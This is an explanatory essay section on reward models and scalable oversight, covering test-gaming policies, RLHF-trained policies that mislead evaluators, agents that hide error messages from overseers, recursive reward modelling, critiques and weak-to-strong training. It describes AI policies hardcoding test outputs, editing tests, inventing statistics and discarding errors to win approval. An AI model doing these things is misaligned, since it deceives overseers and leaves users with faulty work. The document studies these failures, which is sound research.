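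A more detailed reward can help even in mathematics. Jian and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, using either PaTaRM's grades or a rule-based check as the reward. On GSM-8K, a set of school problems, the policy scored 94.3% with PaTaRM and 90.6% with the rule. On the harder Math-500, the scores were 95.2% and 95.0%, a difference of one problem. Jian and colleagues suggest that PaTaRM helps by recognising partly correct reasoning. But they stopped training after 96 steps, and a policy trained for longer might learn to exploit the grader.

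Policies can also game tests. A policy can write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored outputs without doing the calculation. If it has access to the whole project, it can edit the tests or make the program exit with a success code before they run. Passing the tests then no longer means that the task is done.

Faulty programs that pass the tests matter more as tasks get harder. Suppose 2% of faulty programs pass. If a policy solves half of its tasks, about 2% of the programs that earn a reward are faulty. If it solves only 1% of its tasks, about 66% of the rewarded programs are faulty, and training mostly reinforces whatever got them past the tests.

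### What developers use in 2026

Most current training combines these sources. In the lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) lists three methods for turning a pre-trained model into a useful one: fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The process runs over many rounds. In each, the model writes new answers, a reward model or AI judge scores them, and the developer uses the scores to train the model or to select answers for further training.

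Reinforcement learning has become the part of training that uses the most computing. According to Lambert, developers train agents in about a million environments (simulated tasks with their own rewards), and large runs use more than 10,000 processors for weeks. Reinforcement learning took about 5% as many processor-hours as pre-training for DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, and more than 1.7 times as many for Reflection AI's Beam, released in October 2026. Lambert also cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. These figures do not separate verifiable rewards from learned ones, so they don't show how much influence human preferences have lost.

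Several developers now train a specialist model for each domain, then combine what the specialists have learned in a single final model. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and recent GPT models among those trained this way. Each domain can use a different kind of reward, so the final model can be general even if no single reward model is.

This process still draws on learned human preferences. Some developers train scalar reward models on comparisons, and generative reward models such as DeepSeek-GRM also learn from preference data. People also check the judges. *Thomson* lists rewards from AI judges for following a constitution and for keeping to the model's prescribed identity, and its developer ultimately calibrates the rewards for open-ended tasks against experts' preferences. Experts can't review every change to a judge's instructions, so the developer first uses the noise test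 to screen out poor versions. The report states that passing this test does not show that a judge agrees with the experts.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives a reason to keep people involved. Eight AI judges checked whether sources supported the claims in research reports. The cheaper judges did about as well as the expensive ones on this question, but when the judges disagreed, none reliably matched the final human decision.

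### Do written criteria state intent better?

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues argue that tens of thousands of preference labels reveal little about a developer's aims, even when the labels are public, because nobody can read and summarise them all. Anyone can read a list of ten principles, object to one and propose another. They add that a developer has to choose some principles in any case, and that leaving them unwritten hides them.

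Written criteria can supply information that comparisons leave out. When an annotator picks an answer that is both longer and correct, the comparison doesn't record which quality mattered, so the reward model may learn to favour length. A criterion that asks for correctness avoids this ambiguity, and criteria can also cover rare situations that no annotator has seen. Most annotators already work from written criteria. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators how to rank helpfulness against truthfulness, and the reward model then had to infer those instructions from their choices. Giving the instructions directly to a judge avoids the information loss in that step.

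Someone still has to choose the criteria, and at first a handful of researchers did. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues admit that they picked their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and recommend that a wider group revise them. A short list of principles is easier to debate than a mass of labels, but it gives more power to whoever writes it. When forty annotators supply the labels, their disagreements can at least show up in the data.

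An AI judge also has to interpret its written criteria. "Choose the less harmful answer" does not specify whether a frank description of a drug's dangers is harmful, so the judge's training determines how it rates one. The developer may never see the cases where its interpretation differs from the public's. More detailed rubrics leave less room for interpretation, but they bring back the difficulty that led to reward models, which is that people can recognise a good backflip or a good answer without being able to list everything that makes it good. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the medical policies got worse in just the respects that the rubrics omitted.

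Written criteria are better than comparisons for stating the parts of an intention that people can put into words, but comparisons are still needed to find the rest. To check for gaps, a developer can have people compare answers from before and after training without showing them the criteria. If they prefer the old answers even though the new ones score higher on the criteria, the criteria are missing something, and their reasons may show what to add.

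## Can reward models guide work that people cannot judge for themselves?

Each method so far depends on someone who can tell a better answer from a worse one, at least sometimes and given enough time. Leike and colleagues assumed that evaluating an outcome is usually easier than producing it. That holds for a backflip and for most emails, but less reliably for long programs, research and plans.

When annotators can't easily check work, they label how good it looks, and the reward model learns to predict that. A program can run successfully a hundred times and still fail on another input, and a reviewer with several thousand lines of code can take longer to find that input than it took to write the code. Checking a scientific result may mean repeating the analysis. A plan to reorganise a hospital's staffing might look good for a year and then drive out the experienced nurses, but an annotator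 has to label it now.

### More convincing, but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what this does to a policy. They chose two tasks with known answers that take time to check. In one, a 7-billion-parameter policy received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model of the same size wrote programs for algorithm problems that had an average of 34 unit tests each.

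For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked code. Because people wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest unit tests for each problem. This reward correlated with the evaluators' judgements at 0.59, and the evaluators' judgements correlated with one another at 0.63.

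Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged answers from the policy before and after PPO training, without knowing which version had written each answer. The answers covered 250 questions per task. Readers had three minutes per answer, while the students had ten and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
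|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only the questions that both policies got wrong. Training barely changed how often the policies were right, but people approved of their answers more. In the first row, readers choosing between two answers did worse than chance.

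Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained policy's work. Readers used their full three minutes with both policies, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the two policies made different kinds of mistakes. The starting policy's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, while the trained policy's were consistent and sometimes included invented statistics. The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators resorted to testing. For one problem, the trained policy's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the starting policy's program was easier to fault but passed 58.3%.

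The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design, since the reward depended only on passing two simple tests. The reading results are harder to dismiss, because both reward models were based on ordinary human judgements. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the policy became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

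A person needs roughly 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so the experiment shows a gap between hurried and careful judgement. Developers can narrow that gap by paying for more time, but more time doesn't help if careful experts would also be fooled, and then there is no answer key to reveal the problem. Wen and colleagues also tested an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activations. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but on their own policy it was little better than guessing.

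### What the evaluator never sees

An evaluator who judges the available evidence correctly can still reward the wrong behaviour if some of the evidence is missing. ChatGPT users, for example, rate answers without seeing all the web pages the model read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, using an agent that installs software while a person sees only the log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages.

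The numbers below are invented, but the structure follows their example. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. If the log is empty, the person thinks there is a 10% chance that the installation failed and the agent hid the errors, and a 90% chance that the agent never tried. If a hidden failure is worth −6 and not trying is worth 0, the person values an empty log at 0.1 × (−6), or −0.6.

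| What happened | Log | True value | Person's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | Success message | 6 | 6 |
| Failed, errors shown | Error message | −4 | −4 |
| Failed, errors hidden | Empty | −6 | −0.6 |
| Agent did not try | Empty | 0 | −0.6 |

A hidden failure is the worst outcome because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. An agent that tries and shows its errors has a true average value of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1, while one that tries and hides them averages 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0. But a reward model fitted to the person's choices learns the values in the last column, where showing errors averages 1 and hiding them averages 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 2.7. Training therefore produces an agent that hides its errors. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't fix this, because it would only make the estimate of −0.6 more precise.

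The person would have to suspect a hidden failure behind more than two-thirds of empty logs for honesty to score higher. Once the agent hides every error, the person should suspect every empty log, but they don't know the agent's policy. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew the policy would not have this problem.

A person can also be too suspicious. Suppose that another program installs silently when all goes well, which is worth 6, and that the agent can instead print a long report nobody wants to read, which lowers the value to 4. If the person thinks there is only a 30% chance that silence means success, and otherwise assumes the agent did nothing, they value a silent success at only 1.8, so the agent learns to print the report. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and the error-hiding case deceptive inflation. They prove that if each course of events always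 produces the same observations, a policy that looks best but isn't optimal must show at least one of these faults compared with an optimal policy. The proof covers DPO as well as ordinary RLHF.

If developers knew what evaluators believed when they saw each log, they could correct for those beliefs in the loss. In four tests with a simulated evaluator, this correction produced the right behaviour in three, while ordinary training failed in all four. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding error messages, so comparisons between logs can't show which behaviour is better. Real evaluators' beliefs also vary and are hard to measure. For some tasks, it may be simpler to give evaluators the full record, though it can run to thousands of lines.

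### Earlier systems as assistants

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses trained agents to help people evaluate work that they cannot judge alone. A developer first trains an agent, A₁, with ordinary reward modelling on a task that people can judge unaided. A₁ then helps a person to evaluate the work of a second agent, A₂, and the person's assisted judgements train A₂'s reward model. A₂ helps to evaluate A₃, and so on. An agent can help by summarising long documents, finding relevant facts, solving a smaller problem that the person has separated out, or interpreting the new agent's internal workings. The developer could train all the agents together instead of in turn, and they could be copies of one model.

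One of their examples is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. Nobody has to judge the whole paper at once if assistants take parts of the job:

| Question about the paper | What an assistant provides | How a person can check the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent run the experiments it describes? | Places where the paper and the code disagree | Open the cited lines |
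| Do the results support the claims? | Each claim next to the number behind it | Compare the two |
| Is the finding new? | The closest earlier papers, with passages marked | Read the passages |
| Is the writing clear? | A summary of the argument | Read a few pages and compare |

To train the first assistant, annotators might compare two of its reports on a short experiment. In one, the assistant finds that test questions leaked into the training data and names the file. In the other, it finds nothing. Annotators can open the file to see which report is better. Once the assistants are reliable, the person reads their reports on two full papers and picks the better paper. The research agent's reward model is trained on these choices.

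Leike and colleagues compare this to logic. In ordinary reward modelling, the agent proposes x and the person checks a property φ(x). Asking for a program that works on every input is harder:

there is an x such that, for every y, φ(x, y)

The person can't check a program x on every input y. But if an assistant looks for the y most likely to break the program, the person only has to run x on that input. Each further level of assistance lets the person check statements with another "for every" or "there is", and most statements that mathematicians care about have this form with a finite number of levels. The analogy assumes that the assistant searches well. If it misses the one input that breaks the program, the person will see a successful run and approve a faulty program.

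### What has to hold at each level

Each assistant's task must be simpler and narrower than the one it helps to evaluate, or people will be no better at training the assistant than at judging the original work. The parts of the evaluation must also cover everything that matters. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction, as the medical policies trained on rubrics later did with conciseness. In the table above, no assistant checks whether the finding is important, so the research agent might learn to produce papers that are sound, clear and original but trivial. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list of parts and another look for gaps in it.

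When an assistant helps people evaluate a new agent's work, they can check what it reports more easily than what it leaves out. They can quickly open a line of code it cites, but verifying a report of "no problems found" takes as long as checking the work itself. The assistant's training therefore has to include some cases where the developer knows the faults, such as faults someone planted. The assistant must also stay accurate on the new agent's work, even though training pushes that agent towards whatever faults the assistant overlooks.

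Whether mistakes accumulate is a question that Leike and colleagues leave open. A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let eₖ be the share of judgements that are wrong at level k. Suppose that each level adds new errors b and passes on the previous level's errors multiplied by a:

eₖ = a × eₖ₋₁ + b

Suppose b = 2%. If people catch half of the assistant's mistakes, so that a = 0.5, the error rate rises from 2% to 3% and then 3.5%, and never exceeds 4%. If each mistake misleads the training of the next agent, so that a = 1.5, the error rate rises from 2% to 5%, 9.5% and 16%, and passes 26% at the fifth level. The first assistant has the same error rate in both cases, so testing the first level alone would not distinguish them.

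To keep *a* below 1, Leike and colleagues suggest using several assistants or training assistants to look for one another's mistakes. As with ensembles of reward models, this works less well if the assistants make the same errors, as copies of one model probably would.

### Critiques, hits and false alarms

The simplest assistant is a model that writes a critique of an answer for a person to read. It can be judged by its hit rate (the share of faulty answers in which it finds a fault) and its false alarm rate (the share of sound answers in which it claims to find one).

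As a baseline, evaluators working alone in Wen and colleagues' study caught about 70% of wrong programs before the policy's training and 52% after it. On the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model, the share of wrong answers they caught fell from 53% to 30%. The share a critic catches might fall similarly if developers train a policy against its judgements, so they need to measure it on answers from the trained policy.

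False alarms matter more as the policy improves. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones. If 40 of 100 programs are faulty, it flags 32 of them and 12 sound ones, so 73% of its flags are right. If only 5 are faulty, it flags 4 of them and 19 sound ones, so 17% of its flags are right. An evaluator who believed every critique would then penalise nearly five sound programs for each faulty one, and the policy would learn to avoid whatever the critic tends to flag.

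The evaluator can filter out many false critiques if they are easy to check. For example, it takes seconds to test whether an input makes a program crash. If people confirm 90% of the real faults and wrongly accept 10% of the false ones, they reject 3.6 faulty programs and 1.9 sound ones on average, so about two-thirds of their rejections are right. A critique such as "this argument ignores an important counterexample" is harder for people to verify if they don't already understand the subject.

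Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) both studied model-written critiques. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on assisting evaluators, except that of Saunders and colleagues, did not test the help on subtle, misleading errors. Training models to win human approval encourages such errors, so a high detection rate on ordinary bugs could be a poor guide to how well the critiques help evaluators catch them.

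Labels from Skywork AI's annotators improved the reward model far more when the annotators had search engines and AI tools. But in most of the pairs they labelled, one answer was objectively better, and a search or a test run could often identify it. Such help has worked less well on questions that are harder to check. A 2026 study of weak and strong models found this even when the assistant was much more capable than the evaluator.

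### Learning from a weaker teacher

Researchers can study the limits of human evaluators before AI systems surpass them by using a small model in place of the human. In this method, called weak-to-strong training, the small model labels preference pairs and a stronger model learns a reward model from the labels. Researchers hope the stronger model will become more accurate than the small one.

Whether a reward model can guide work that people cannot judge depends on the mistakes of its teacher, the source of its preference labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better answer in 70% of pairs. If its mistakes follow no pattern, most labels on any group of similar pairs are still right, and a reward model (the student) that learns the overall trend can be right on well over 70%. But if the teacher goes wrong exactly when the worse answer sounds more confident, a capable student can learn that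 pattern too, in which case it will reproduce every label and be right on only 70%.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested what happens to the student's gains when the preference data change. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each, they trained a teacher with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters on half of the original labels. For every pair in the other half, the teacher gave a probability q that the first answer was better. An 8-billion-parameter student then learned to give its own probability p, with the loss

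loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. The researchers tested teacher and student on new pairs from the same dataset and on the other two datasets in the category, with no further training. They used two model families, Llama and Qwen.

The results are somewhat better than the title suggests. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model family and training dataset, the student beat its teacher by about 1.2 percentage points on familiar data and about 2.4 points on the other datasets. It did better in 22 of the 24 transfers. But gains on the training dataset poorly predicted gains on other datasets. For example, a Llama student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data gained 3.1 points on that dataset and nothing on the RAIL dataset.

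Beating a teacher that also struggles with new data isn't a demanding standard. Le and colleagues also compared the students with a ceiling, the accuracy of equally large models trained on the original labels. Students were 1.01 points below the ceiling on familiar data and 6.37 points below it on the other datasets. Weak labels account for only 1.15 of those 6.37 points. The rest would have remained if the students had learned from the original labels, so most of the loss came from moving between datasets, which is a problem for any reward model.

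Their method, ANCHOR, reduced the loss a little by keeping the student closer to its pre-trained state. It adds a penalty for the average squared distance between the student's hidden states and those of the untouched pre-trained model. The student then slightly exceeded the ceiling on familiar data and came within 5.45 points of it on other data. Training took about 14% longer in a typical run. In one transfer, the student still did 2.6 points worse than its teacher.

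Another method in the comparison, SEAM, resembles assisted evaluation. The strong model writes reasons for and against the answers, and the weak model chooses the label. With Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, the student was 10 points more accurate than the teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data but almost 16 points less accurate on HelpSteer3 itself. On average, SEAM left students 8.73 points below the ceiling on familiar data, a much larger gap than plain weak labels produced. A 1-billion-parameter model is a poor substitute for a person, but the result suggests that reasons from a stronger system can make a weaker evaluator's labels worse.

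The study is also an easier test than the situation it represents, because people can judge most of its pairs. Its datasets differ in prompts, writing style and annotators as well as in preferences. When answers are persuasive but wrong, human evaluators make systematic mistakes, as Wen and colleagues' readers did, and a strong student model may learn them.

### Judging research proposals

Leike and colleagues thought research was a promising case for assisted evaluation because peer reviewers routinely assess work they could not easily have done themselves. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could do part of the reviewers' job by choosing between proposals for AI safety research. No one can quickly check such a choice, because a project's value may become clear only years later, if at all.

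Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to research questions based partly on 93 human-written proposals. Four experienced researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text.

Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion. It rose to 68% for choices that researchers made after discussion and reported strong confidence in. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

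The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although they lead general tests of agents. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, and the test has too few pairs to rank them reliably.

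Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to pay too much attention to how directly each one answered it, which better instructions might correct. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about 10 minutes on each proposal and objected that Fable had used little reasoning and no web search. With more effort, both the researchers and Fable might judge better, and the researchers' choices might differ from the ones in the benchmark.

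The 77% also comes from unusually clear cases, since the filtering removed pairs on which researchers were unsure or saw little difference. A reward model for research would have to rank close cases too, where experts' labels are noisier. Combining many AI judgements could help in principle. If 13 judges were each right 60% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 77% of the time. Thirteen runs of the same model would share most of their mistakes, so taking their majority would help less.

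Models do much better at research when they can check their ideas with experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The best human expert attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score. Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. Chen and colleagues' automated safety researchers, which beat human ideas on measurable failures, had similar feedback because a benchmark judged each attempt. But in both projects, people had already chosen the problem and defined the score. Choosing between proposals in TASTE requires judging which problems deserve that effort, and the only labels available for that came from experts who often disagreed.
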